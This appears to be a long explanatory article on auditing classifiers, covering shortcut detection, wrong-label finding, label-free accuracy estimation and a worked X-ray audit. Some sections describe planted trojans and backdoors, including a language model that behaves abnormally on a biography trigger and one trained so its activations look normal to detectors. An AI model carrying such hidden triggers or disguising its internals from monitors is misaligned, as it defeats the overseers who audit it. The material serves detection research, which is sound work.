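| Waterbirds or landbirds | background | 45.9% | 63.8% | 43.7% |
| Blond or not blond (CelebA) | gender | 43.4% | 53.8% | 45.4% |
| Handwritten digits | colour | 31.2% | 23.0% | 11.1% |

The gain of 17.9 percentage points on Waterbirds is good evidence that the method found the shortcut. Another model's suggested names for the flagged concepts were "bamboo" for landbirds and "wave" for waterbirds. The gain of 10.4 points on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, is harder to interpret because the result of removing random concepts was very uncertain (±17.9 points). On the digits, removing the flagged concepts lowered performance, possibly because colour and shape were too entangled to separate.

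The flagged CelebA concepts also correlated only weakly with gender. Among the statistically significant correlations, the average strength was 0.16 for flagged concepts and 0.12 for the others, compared with 0.39 and 0.15 for backgrounds in Waterbirds. Vitry and colleagues suggest that gender is spread across the whole face, while small crops capture only parts of it, such as hair length, lips and eye make-up. An auditor would therefore get a list of hair and make-up concepts, and someone would still have to recognise that they all relate to gender.

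The method can raise false alarms too. In digit classifiers trained without a colour shortcut, it flagged one or two concepts per model on average at the 0.55 threshold, and removing them lowered worst-group accuracy from 88% to between 76% and 82%. The method also needs the classifier to make enough mistakes, so a very accurate classifier would have to be tested on harder images.

Group labels are still valuable when available. The researchers needed them to measure worst-group accuracy and used known backgrounds to choose the threshold. Methods that retrain a classifier using group labels have reached 87 to 93% on Waterbirds and 81 to 89% on CelebA, although the Waterbirds figures come from a larger network.

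### When the labels themselves are wrong

Learning from a network's mistakes only works if the labels are right. If an annotator mislabels a dog with a patch as "cat" and the network also predicts "cat", the network's error looks like a correct prediction. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to find such labels in the training data.

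The obvious approach is to look for examples with a high loss, where the network disagrees with the label. This works early in training. But a network trained for long enough memorises its wrong labels and then predicts them confidently, so their loss becomes small. Li and colleagues look instead at which weights an example would change if training continued. For example i with label y, they calculate the gradient of the loss for each weight in several late layers, written gᵢ(y), and divide the absolute values by their sum:

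qᵢ(y) = |gᵢ(y)| / ‖gᵢ(y)‖₁

They call this the gradient allocation. Memorising a label shrinks the whole gradient, but dividing by the sum cancels the shrinkage and leaves the pattern.

The pattern depends on both the picture and the label. For a single input position, the gradient of a weight is the activation coming into it multiplied by the error signal coming back from the loss. Suppose that a layer has two inputs and two outputs, so it has four weights. A cat gives the inputs the activations (3, 1), and a dog gives them (1, 3). The label "cat" sends back errors of relative size (3, 1), and the label "dog" sends back (1, 3). The gradients are then in these proportions:

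| Picture | Label | Gradient pattern | Similarity to typical "cat" | Similarity to typical "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | cat | 9, 3, 3, 1 | 1 | 0.36 |
| Dog | dog | 1, 3, 3, 9 | 0.36 | 1 |
| Cat | dog | 3, 1, 9, 3 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

An input's similarity to a class is the cosine between its allocation and the average allocation of that class. This assumes that most labels are right. The margin of a label is the input's similarity to the labelled class minus its similarity to the closest other class. The mislabelled cat has a margin of 0.6 − 0.6 = 0.

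The label-swap test then gives the example the label of the closest other class and calculates the margin again. With the label "cat", the mislabelled cat gets a margin of 1 − 0.36 = 0.64. This is higher than its original margin of 0, so the test flags the label and proposes "cat" instead. For a correctly labelled cat, swapping lowers the margin from 0.64 to 0, so the test doesn't flag it. The test compares two margins for the same example, so nobody has to choose a threshold.

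CIFAR-10N is a collection of small photographs labelled by people, and about 40% of the labels in its noisiest version are wrong. Li and colleagues trained two networks on it until they had memorised at least 99% of the wrong labels. Gradient allocation still separated wrong labels from right ones with an AUC of 0.94 to 0.96, compared with only 0.73 to 0.76 for the loss and for two scores based on gradient size. With one of the networks, the test found 72% of the wrong labels, and 97% of the labels it flagged were wrong. Retraining that network without the flagged examples raised its test accuracy from 72% to 89%.

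The share of flagged labels also gives an estimate of how many are wrong:

share flagged = true share wrong × recall / precision

Recall is the share of wrong labels that the test flags, and precision is the share of flagged labels that are wrong. For the same network, the test flagged 28.9% of the labels, an underestimate of the 39.4% that were wrong. Counting disagreements between predictions and labels gave a much worse estimate of 0.6%. On text, the method's average AUC was only 0.72, and it usually flagged 1 to 12% of the labels when nearly 40% were wrong.

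The auditor doesn't need to see the data. The data's owner can do the calculations and send the auditor 24 numbers per example for a ten-class problem, which are enough to reproduce every flag. A decoder trained to reconstruct the images from these numbers did no better than guessing the average image of the class. But the auditor has to trust that the owner calculated the numbers honestly.

Li and colleagues' method needs no clean labels, but it can find only labels that are inconsistent with the others. Suppose annotators label every patched animal "cat" and every other animal "dog". These labels are all correct if the patch is an official tag, but half of them may be wrong if the patch is there by accident. The images, labels and network are the same in both cases, so the method flags the same examples.

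### Estimating accuracy from confidence

An auditor might have labelled images from the training period but only unlabelled images from the period of use. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, estimate accuracy on the new images from the classifier's confidence, for example the probability it gives to its predicted class. They choose a threshold t so that, on the labelled images,

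share of images with confidence below t = error rate

If a classifier gets 10% of the labelled images wrong, the threshold t is set so that 10% of those images have confidence below it. The estimated error rate on the new images is the share with confidence below the same t. If that share is 25%, the estimated accuracy is 75%.

This can work even when the classifier relies on a shortcut. Suppose the patches are an accident, and 90% of cats and 10% of dogs in the labelled data have one. The three-unit network gets 90% of these animals right. If we convert its scores to probabilities with 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), its confidence is 88% when shape and patch agree and 73% when they don't. All its errors are in the second group, so the threshold lies between 73% and 88%. If patches are random in the new data, half the animals fall below the threshold, so the estimated accuracy is 50%, which is correct.

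Garg and colleagues prove a similar result for a simple classifier that uses one real feature and one spurious one. The proof assumes that the classifier gives the real feature some positive weight. If the three-unit network ignored shape completely, its confidence would depend only on the patch, and we couldn't use it to tell which animals the network got wrong. The proof also assumes that the real feature is as distinct in the new data as in the old. If it is less distinct, the estimate can be wrong.

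Now suppose every cat in the labelled data has a patch and no dog does. The labelled data, the new images and the network's confidence are then identical in the two worlds. Any method that uses only these must give the same accuracy estimate in both, although the true accuracy is 100% in one and 50% in the other.

Garg and colleagues prove the general version. For an arbitrary classifier, it is possible to determine accuracy on new data only if the labelled data, the unlabelled inputs and the auditor's assumptions together determine the correct class probabilities for every new input. Two common assumptions are strong enough:

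- Under covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes, but the correct class for a given input doesn't, and every kind of new input also occurs in the labelled data.
- Under label shift, the proportions of the classes change, but the inputs within each class look the same as before.

These assumptions can give different error rates for the same classifier and data, and the data may not show which one holds.

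In experiments, the method's average error was 0.8 percentage points on newly collected versions of ImageNet. It was 7 to 18 points when the new images showed unfamiliar subtypes of a class, such as breeds missing from the training data. The method still did better than the alternatives in those cases, but an error of 18 points would be too large for most audits.

Later methods rely on other assumptions instead of confidence. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* uses the class proportions in the training labels as a reference. Most of its estimation errors were below 10 percentage points, and they didn't clearly increase as the detector's predictions drifted from the training labels. The method should be less reliable if the true proportions change.

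In *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) use CLIP, a network trained on images and captions, as a partial substitute for labels. They combine CLIP's predictions with the classifier's and measure how well the classifier agrees with the result. The average error of their performance estimates was 6.53 points, slightly better than the 6.72 of the best earlier method. The estimates also depend on what CLIP learned the classes to mean. CLIP would probably classify a dog with a patch as a dog, which is helpful if the patch is an accident but wrong if it is an official tag.

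### Estimating accuracy from circuits

In *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026) try to predict which classifiers will do best on a new kind of image without any examples of it. ("OOD" stands for "out of distribution", meaning unlike the training data.) They reason that a robust classifier should recognise a dog in much the same way in a photograph and a painting, and differently from how it recognises a horse.

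They extract a separate circuit for each class and each kind of image. To do this, they set units to zero one at a time on images with that class label, keep the units that most affect the class score, and connect those that influence each other. They then calculate the similarity S_ij between the circuit for class i in one kind of image and the circuit for class j in another. For C classes, the circuit alignment score is

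CAS = (1/C) Σᵢ S_ii − (1/(C(C − 1))) Σ over i ≠ j of S_ij

For example, suppose the dog circuits have a similarity of 0.8 across photographs and paintings, and the horse circuits 0.6. If the two dog–horse comparisons give 0.3 and 0.2, the score is 0.7 − 0.25 = 0.45.

Banerjee and colleagues compared 48 classifiers on PACS, a dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. They trained on three kinds of image and tested on the fourth. The alignment score had a rank correlation of 0.88 with accuracy on the new kind. The correlation was 0.73 for accuracy on labelled images of the familiar kinds, and 0.58 for the confidence method of Garg and colleagues, which used unlabelled images of the new kind. On two larger datasets, the alignment score had correlations of 0.82 and 0.79.

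The method needs considerably more than the weights, although the paper describes it as prediction from the weights alone. It uses class labels to sort the images, and it needs several kinds of image, because with one kind its correlation with accuracy was only about 0.4 to 0.5. It trains small added modules inside each network and looks for circuits among them, so an auditor who has only a frozen model would be examining a modified version of it. The method also sets units to zero, which Geng and colleagues found to be an unreliable way to choose between circuits.

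The theoretical guarantee depends on two assumptions. One is that classifiers with higher accuracy on new kinds of image also have higher average alignment scores. Banerjee and colleagues checked this on their 48 classifiers but did not prove it, except for a related result about perfectly accurate ones. The other is that the available kinds of image are a random sample of those the classifier will meet. In that case, the chance of ranking two classifiers in the wrong order is at most

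σ² / (M · m²)

where M is the number of kinds of image, m is the average difference between the two classifiers' scores, and σ is how much that difference varies. If σ equals m, three kinds of image guarantee only that the chance is no more than one in three.

A classifier can also rely on the same shortcut across image styles. If cats have red patches in photographs, paintings and cartoons, the cat circuit could detect patches in all three, and the alignment score could be high. Banerjee and colleagues warn that a high score is not evidence that individual predictions are correct. An auditor also can't learn from a ranking whether even the best classifier is accurate enough to use.

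### How many labels are enough

When no assumption is safe, the auditor has to label some of the new data. Estimating overall accuracy may not take much work. Labeling 400 randomly chosen images gives a 95% margin of error of at most about 5 percentage points.

Guarantees for every class are harder to achieve without labels. In *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, Han, Qu and colleagues (2026) study classifiers that can return a set of possible classes, such as "cat or dog", when they are unsure. The aim is for the set to include the correct class for, say, 90% of the members of each class. They prove that a method without new labels may have to return unnecessarily large sets. In the shelter, a method that had to work in both worlds would often have to answer "cat or dog" for a dog with a patch, although a single answer would be enough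 in either world.

Their solution is to label a sample from each class. The smallest number of labels per class that can support a useful threshold is

log(δ / 2K) / log(1 − α), rounded up

where K is the number of classes, α is the acceptable share of misses and δ is the acceptable chance that the guarantee fails. With two classes, α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this is 42 labels per class. With fewer, the method has to include that class in every answer. Estimating the thresholds precisely takes more labels, and halving the acceptable error roughly quadruples the number. Rare classes add to the cost. If only 1% of the animals are cats, an auditor who labels images at random would need about 4,200 of them to find 42 cats.

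A faithful explanation can reduce the number of labels needed to answer a narrower question. Once the auditor knows that the patch determines the decisions, they can use the activations to find dog-shaped animals with a patch (h1 = 0 and h2 = 3) and ask an expert to label only those. Ten such images would show whether the patch is a shortcut. If 1% of the images are of this kind, a random sample would need about 1,000 images to include ten. The auditor would still need a random sample to estimate how often the classifier is wrong.

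## Which kind of explanation suits which audit

An auditor choosing a method needs to know how often each one finds a real flaw. Researchers can measure this by planting a flaw, so they know what the audit should find. The results differ greatly between networks with a few named inputs and networks that take images as input.

### Language models as auditors of clinical networks

In *Computation, not weight access*, Liu and Yang (2026) used language models as auditors. They simulated patients with bleeding around the brain and trained small networks to predict death within a month. Most of the networks had 20 named inputs. Ten were clinical facts, such as age, and ten were invented laboratory values, so that medical knowledge couldn't help the auditor find a flaw involving those values.

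Each network contained at most one planted relationship. In some networks, laboratory value 3 raised the risk only when it was above 6. In others, values 5 and 8 raised the risk only when both were high. "Null" networks contained neither relationship. The auditor had to write a simple formula that imitated the network, and passed if the formula contained the planted relationship with the right sign and at least half its real strength. The table gives the results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

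| What Astra received | Weights in the network | Relationship recovered | False alarms on null networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weights as text, no tools | 353 | 12 of 12 | 0 of 3 |
| The weights as text, no tools | 1,217 | 5 of 6 | 0 of 3 |
| The weights as text, no tools | 3,457 | 4 of 6 | 0 of 3 |
| A calculator containing the weights | 353 to 38,401 | 27 of 27 | 0 of 15 |
| A calculator that returned only predictions | 3,457 or 38,401 | 12 of 12 | 0 of 6 |

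With a calculator, Astra recovered the relationship in all 39 runs and raised no false alarms in 21. It did equally well with black-box and white-box access, and a typical run took 13 minutes.

In a second test, the flaw was in the training labels. Liu and Yang lowered the recorded risk of death for women farmers over 65, about 4% of the patients, as if many of them had gone home to die and nobody had recorded their deaths. The network learned the error, so a woman in this group whose predicted risk should have been 30% would typically get about 8%.

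With the calculator, Astra found the subgroup in all six runs, three with the weights and three without. It fitted a simple additive formula to the network's predictions and looked for patients whose predicted risk was far from the formula's. On a control network that had learned from correct labels, it raised one false alarm in six runs. Astra used no true outcomes, so it could show that the network treats these women differently but not that this is a mistake.

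A short script that used only predictions did about as well as the language models other than Astra. It found the subgroup in under a second but put the age limit at 70. Two of the three other models made the same mistake, and the third missed the subgroup. Liu and Yang wrote the script knowing what form the flaw would take, whereas Astra designed its own search and got the age limit almost exactly right.

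Astra also reported accidental features of the networks. For example, networks with the planted threshold on value 3 had learned interactions between value 3 and other laboratory values, although the formula used to simulate the data did not include these interactions. The same interactions appeared in three networks trained on different resamples of the same patients. An auditor therefore can't assume that a pattern is real just because it reappears after retraining.

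Repairing a network was the only task that required access to its weights, and Astra was weakest at it. When Astra tried to correct the predictions for women farmers, it changed other patients' predictions slightly more than a script did.

### Why images are harder

This is strong evidence that an auditor of a small model with named inputs should start by querying it instead of asking for its weights. Liu and Yang warn that their results may not carry over to real clinical data, other types of model or flaws whose form is unknown. Images add further difficulties.

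If a classifier has 20 inputs, a script can test all 190 pairs. But a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, which form more than 11 billion pairs. The pixels also have no useful names, so an auditor needs edited pictures, concept labels or access to activations to test for something like a red patch.

Predictions were also sufficient because Liu and Yang asked only how the inputs affect the output. An auditor who wants to know which mechanism produced the output may need to examine the network's internals, because networks with different mechanisms can give identical outputs.

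In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted shortcuts in image classifiers. One classifier estimated age groups from hand X-rays, and the training X-rays of children before puberty carried a hospital tag. Others learned from images with a striped pattern or a blurred background. They counted a classifier as relying on a shortcut if adding the shortcut to other images made the classifier predict the linked class more than 85% of the time.

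Researchers compared attribution maps with an ideal map that highlighted only the tag, using a similarity scale on which identical images score 1 and unrelated ones almost 0. Four gradient-based methods scored 0.65 to 0.81 for the hand classifier that relied on the tag, and 0.46 to 0.61 for a classifier that ignored it. A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence that the classifier relies on it. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background.

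They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend using a dog-breed classifier. The scale ran from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The table shows the median answers for classifiers that relied on a shortcut.

| Explanation shown | Not told about possible shortcuts | Told about them |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution map (SmoothGrad) | 3 | 3 |
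| Concept test (TCAV) | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 |

Explanations made people who didn't know about the shortcuts more cautious, but not enough to reject the classifier. The only people who rejected it knew about the shortcuts and had seen the concept test, TCAV. TCAV measures whether moving the activations towards a concept raises a class score, so someone has to think of the concept first. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) reached a more favourable conclusion about some explanation methods, and proposed a score for comparing types of explanation when the shortcut is unknown.

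Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, set a harder task. They planted 12 trojans in a classifier of ImageNet photographs. A trojan is a hidden rule that links a trigger to an unrelated class. One trojan made the classifier tend to answer "cicada" when a photograph contained a fork. Other triggers were pasted patches, such as a smiley face, or the visual style of the whole image.

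In one study, researchers gave 16 attribution methods pictures that contained a trigger patch, and most struggled to locate it better than a simple edge detector. They also tested nine methods that generate pictures meant to make the classifier output a chosen class, so the auditor doesn't need an image containing the trigger. People looked at the generated pictures and chose the trigger from eight options. Even with the best methods, they were right less than half the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. No method revealed the triggers based on an image's style.

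Pictures that activated the class's output unit were more helpful than pictures for the ten hidden neurons that most increased that output. The researchers suggest that groups of neurons detect the trigger together and that many individual neurons show irrelevant features. It therefore makes sense for an auditor who already suspects a particular class to start from its output.

*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports that a new method beat the record of 49%, and that two entries identified all four secret triggers, each a common object such as a spoon. Style triggers remained very difficult to find. Real flaws may be harder to find than these trojans, because planting a trojan tends to create an unusually strong link between the trigger and a class.

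A US intelligence research programme reached similar conclusions about deliberate sabotage. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two main ways to detect it. Looking for statistical anomalies in the weights is fast and needs no inputs, but works best on small models when there are other models to compare them with. Searching for an input that triggers the planted behaviour takes much more computation, but was arguably the most successful approach, especially as models grew. The programme also found "natural" trojans, shortcuts that a model learns by accident and that an attacker could exploit.

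### Rulers, pacemakers and chest drains

Medical images contain shortcuts that nobody added deliberately. In *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025) studied a skin-lesion classifier whose training photographs often showed rulers beside malignant lesions and colourful plasters beside benign ones.

The researchers first calculated an attribution map for each melanoma photograph and grouped similar maps. This revealed a black circle, of the kind a microscope leaves, that they had inserted. It didn't reveal rulers, because their position varies between photographs. Grouping the photographs by how much each hidden unit contributed to the class score revealed both the circle and the rulers. This second method attributes an output to internal features, so it combines the two kinds of explanation.

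Neither grouping needs labels for the artefacts, but an expert has to decide whether an unusual group reflects an artefact or a rare but medically valid sign. A more serious problem is that grouping can miss common artefacts. In one dataset, an artificial timestamp was so common among images of diseased patients that it didn't always stand out as unusual. Delzer and Bender also found that grouping attribution maps struggles with complex features and very rare subgroups.

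Once an expert has identified a few images with an artefact, the activations can help find more. Pahde and colleagues train a probe for the artefact. Its weights give a direction h, and the score of any other image is

artefact score = h · a(x)

where a(x) is its list of activations. Annotators start with the highest scores, so they find the artefact without checking every image. In this way, the researchers found rulers and pacemakers that existing annotations had missed. Directions usually worked better than single neurons, but the choice of layer mattered. For example, early layers failed to identify pacemakers.

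Chest drains show why an expert is necessary. A drain is a tube used to treat a collapsed lung (pneumothorax), so it often appears on these patients' X-rays. A classifier that detects drains may look accurate while missing untreated patients, who need the diagnosis most. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026), the training set contains 576 X-rays with both a collapsed lung and a drain, and 576 with neither. A classifier could get every one of these images right by detecting drains, and the labels would not reveal it. The researchers did not name the shortcut in advance, but had an AI agent look for it.

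### Right answers from the wrong mechanism

A classifier can also give the right answer for an unusual reason. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) try to detect this one input at a time. They use a small trusted set of labelled examples, on which the model is believed to work normally. They change the model's weights slightly, many times, and record how the loss changes on the trusted examples and on the new input. If the model uses the same wing detector to classify two pictures of aeroplanes, damaging that detector should raise the loss on both.

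The loss normally requires the correct class. Keenan and colleagues use the predicted class for the new input, because they want to explain what the model did. Their basic score is

score(x) = average over trusted examples z of corr( loss(z), loss(x, predicted class of x) )

where the correlation is taken over the changes to the weights. A low score suggests an unusual mechanism. In this invented example, each column is one change to the weights:

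| Loss on | Change 1 | Change 2 | Change 3 | Correlation with the trusted picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted aeroplane | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | – |
| New aeroplane | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Picture with a hidden trigger | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 |

The researchers tested the method on image classifiers with backdoors, also called trojans. They rated each defence on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 means the defence changes nothing. When 5% of the training images contained the trigger, their best method for checking inputs one at a time averaged 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the best earlier defence. With 0.1%, the averages were 0.63 and 0.59, so neither was much use. The researchers also chose the alarm threshold that gave the best rating, which an auditor with no known examples of the backdoor couldn't do.

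The method worked especially well on language models. One model responded abnormally if the user's biography described a software engineer. The method distinguished these cases with an AUC of 0.98, compared with 0.76 for the best of four activation-based methods. On a model deliberately trained to make its activations look normal, it reached 1.00, compared with 0.91 for the best alternative. An auditor who doesn't trust the supplier therefore shouldn't rely on activations alone.

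Each check requires running the model and computing its gradients many times, so Keenan and colleagues suggest first using a detector that needs less compute. A bigger limitation is that the trusted set defines what counts as normal. If a cat classifier relies on a red patch in every trusted picture of a cat, relying on the patch counts as normal. The method can therefore find a mechanism that differs from the usual one, but not a shortcut that the model always uses.

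### Matching the question to the method

| Question | Method to start with | Access | Labels | Main cost | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why did the model refuse this person? | Change the person's details and query again | Black-box | None | A few queries per detail | The changed details describe an impossible person |
| What does the model rely on in general? | Remove features from many inputs and count changed decisions | Black-box for named inputs, usually white-box for images | Concept labels for images | At least two runs per input | The sample lacks unusual combinations |
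| Does it contain an unexpected feature? | Group activations or internal contributions, then ask an expert | White-box | None for the search | Expert time | The feature is too common to stand out, or absent from the sample |
| Did an update change it? | Run both versions on the same inputs | Black-box, to both versions | None to find changes, true labels to judge them | Two runs per input | The sample misses the cases that changed |
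| Is it accurate for a subgroup? | Compare predictions with correct classes | Black-box | True labels and group labels | Labelling | The labels contain the same error as the model |

### Explaining a refusal

In Europe and the United States, the law can require an explanation of an individual decision. In case C-203/22, a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The EU Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that the customer had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that actually produced the result. Giving the customer a complex formula would not satisfy this right. The Court suggested that a company might satisfy it by explaining how far different personal data would have changed the result. If a company claims the information is a trade secret, it has to give the information to the authority or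 court, which decides what the customer may see.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when certain high-risk systems contribute to decisions that significantly affect them. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the starting date. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying the main requirements for these systems until 2 December 2027 at the latest. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those requirements, but it depends on which systems count as high-risk, so anyone relying on it should check the current text.

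In the United States, Regulation B entitles people to the specific principal reasons why a lender refused them credit. The lender cannot just say that they did not reach the qualifying score. The official commentary accepts several ways of choosing the reasons. For example, a lender can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average among applicants who only just passed, or with the average among all applicants.

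The choice of baseline can change which factor shows the largest shortfall. Suppose an applicant gets 10 points for income and 15 for length of employment. Compared with applicants who just passed, who average 20 and 30, the applicant's larger shortfall is in employment. Compared with all applicants, who average 35 and 28, it is in income.

None of these rules requires an explanation of hidden units, and a list of active neurons would be unlikely to help someone who wanted to know what to change. A counterfactual is more useful to that person because it shows a similar input that gets a different decision, such as the same application with a higher income.

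A counterfactual can also help an auditor. Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri (2022), in *XAudit*, prove that, for a linear classifier, the closest counterfactual to a single input shows whether the classifier uses a given feature. The three-unit network is linear for inputs between 0 and 1:

z = s + 3c + 0·t − 2

If we allow fractions, the smallest change that brings the long-coated cat with a patch from (1, 1, 1) down to z = 0 moves it to (0.8, 0.4, 1). The changes in shape, patch and coat are 0.2, 0.6 and 0, in proportion to their weights of 1, 3 and 0. Without explanations, an auditor could query random pairs of inputs that differ only in one feature. They would need about 300 pairs for a 95% chance of finding an effect that occurs in 1% of pairs. Testing pairs works for any classifier, whereas the single-query result holds only for linear ones.

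Yadav and colleagues' main results assume that the company gives truthful explanations. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, drop this assumption. Their auditor sees only the decisions and explanations for a random sample of people. An explanation such as "the model refuses people like you whose income is below €20,000" applies only to a small group. To check it, the auditor needs other members of the group, so the required sample grows roughly in proportion to

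1 / (share of people to whom the explanation applies)

The share of cases that a linear explanation covers accurately can be tiny when there are many features. In one mathematical example with d features, a linear explanation either misdescribes at least a sixth of the cases it covers or covers at most 3^(1−d) of all cases. With 20 features, that limit is about one case in 1.2 billion.

The proof covers many common methods but not Shapley values. It also assumes that the auditor can't choose the inputs. An auditor who can submit altered copies of an application can test an explanation directly, so a regulator should ask for query access as well as a file of past explanations.

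### Finding what the model relies on

When a classifier has a few named inputs, an auditor can follow Liu and Yang and use a script to vary them singly and in pairs. For images, the auditor first has to find features to vary. Cluster paths and similar groupings of activations can suggest candidates, and removing a candidate shows whether decisions depend on it.

The test should include unusual combinations, such as inputs that have the feature but not its usual class. The auditor has to create any that the sample lacks, for example by pasting a tag onto other X-rays. Adebayo and colleagues' 85% test works this way and gives more direct evidence than an attribution map.

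To find a feature they didn't expect, auditors need to search more widely. Grouping internal features is a good way to start looking for an accidental shortcut. If auditors suspect sabotage, they should also generate inputs that produce each suspicious class, because the trigger probably isn't in their images.

### Comparing a model before and after an update

Comparing weights is a poor way to detect a change in behaviour. Liu and Yang reordered the hidden units of two small networks and reversed the signs of half of them. This changed every weight but no predictions, and Astra found the same relationships as before. Comparing activations can also mislead, because retraining only the last layer can change decisions without changing any hidden activation.

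It is better to run both versions on the same inputs and count the disagreements. Suppose they disagree on 300 of 10,000 images. Their accuracy on this sample can then differ by at most 3 percentage points, and only those 300 images need labels to find the exact difference. If the new version is right on 180 of them, the old version on 100 and neither on 20, the update has improved accuracy by

(180 − 100) / 10,000 = 0.8 percentage points

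An auditor with white-box access can also compare features to explain the change. One entry in the 2024 competition found triggers by listing concepts that affected the altered classifier but not a clean one. The same comparison could work between an old version and a new one if the old version is trustworthy.

### Measuring accuracy for a subgroup

Explanations can't replace correct classes here, and recorded outcomes can also be wrong. If an auditor tested Liu and Yang's biased network against the same hospital's records, it would probably look accurate for older women farmers, because the records omit the deaths that the network fails to predict. The auditor would need death certificates or another independent source.

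Attribution can help decide which images to check. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (Achara, Manickam and colleagues, 2026) compares a classifier's attribution maps with those of two other models, one trained to predict a sensitive attribute, such as sex, and one trained on balanced data to predict the original class. If the classifier's maps highlight the same regions as the attribute model's, beyond what the balanced model explains, the classifier may be using a shortcut. The paper then groups images with similar patterns and reports that this can identify sets containing a large share of the errors. The method requires a known attribute, labelled data and two additional models, so it suits a developer or a well-equipped auditor.

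### One audit from start to finish

Suppose a hospital wants to audit a classifier that flags collapsed lungs on X-rays. The hospital has the classifier's weights, 20,000 of its own unlabeled X-rays, and some of a radiologist's time. The numbers in this example are invented.

1. **Record and group the activations.** The auditor runs all the X-rays through the network and groups them by their activations at several layers. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which shortcuts spread across the whole image emerged in early layers, and localised ones, such as a red square, in later layers.
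2. **Name the groups.** The radiologist looks at 20 X-rays from each group and says what they have in common, without making any diagnoses. In one group, most patients have a chest drain.
3. **Find the other drains.** The radiologist marks 100 X-rays with a drain and 100 without. The auditor uses them to score the rest, and the radiologist checks the uncertain ones. About 1,000 X-rays show a drain.
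4. **Read the predictions.** The classifier flags 850 of the 1,000 X-rays with a drain and 760 of the 19,000 without. This could be correct, because patients with drains often do have a collapsed lung.
5. **Remove the drain.** The auditor paints over the drain in the 850 flagged X-rays, and 300 lose their flag. Painting over a similar area elsewhere removes only 20 flags. Removing the drain direction from the activations gives a similar result, so the classifier relies on drains.
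6. **Buy labels.** The radiologist diagnoses a random sample from each of four groups, 650 X-rays in all.

| Group | X-rays | Diagnosed | Collapsed lungs found | Estimate for the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drain, flagged | 850 | 100 | 60 | 510 |
| Drain, not flagged | 150 | 50 | 5 | 15 |
| No drain, flagged | 760 | 100 | 70 | 532 |
| No drain, not flagged | 18,240 | 400 | 4 | 182 |

The classifier catches about 97% of collapsed lungs in patients with a drain (510 of 525), but only about 75% in patients without one (532 of 714). It also wrongly flags 72% of patients who have a drain but no collapsed lung, compared with about 1% of patients who have neither. The reliance on drains is therefore a harmful shortcut, which the auditor couldn't have known after step 5.

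The figure of 75% is still very uncertain, because it depends on four cases in the last group. Chance in that group alone could put it anywhere from about 53% to 91%. More labels for X-rays with drains would hardly narrow that range. If the radiologist diagnosed another 1,200 X-rays from the last group and found collapsed lungs at the same rate, the range would narrow to about 64% to 84%.

The auditor could save some of this work by using the 70 confirmed cases without drains to learn another direction in the activations, then ranking the X-rays in the last group by it. Diagnosing only the highest-ranked X-rays would find missed patients quickly but would exaggerate how common they are. The radiologist should therefore diagnose a larger share of the high-ranked X-rays and a smaller random share of the rest, and the auditor should weight the results by the number of X-rays in each part.
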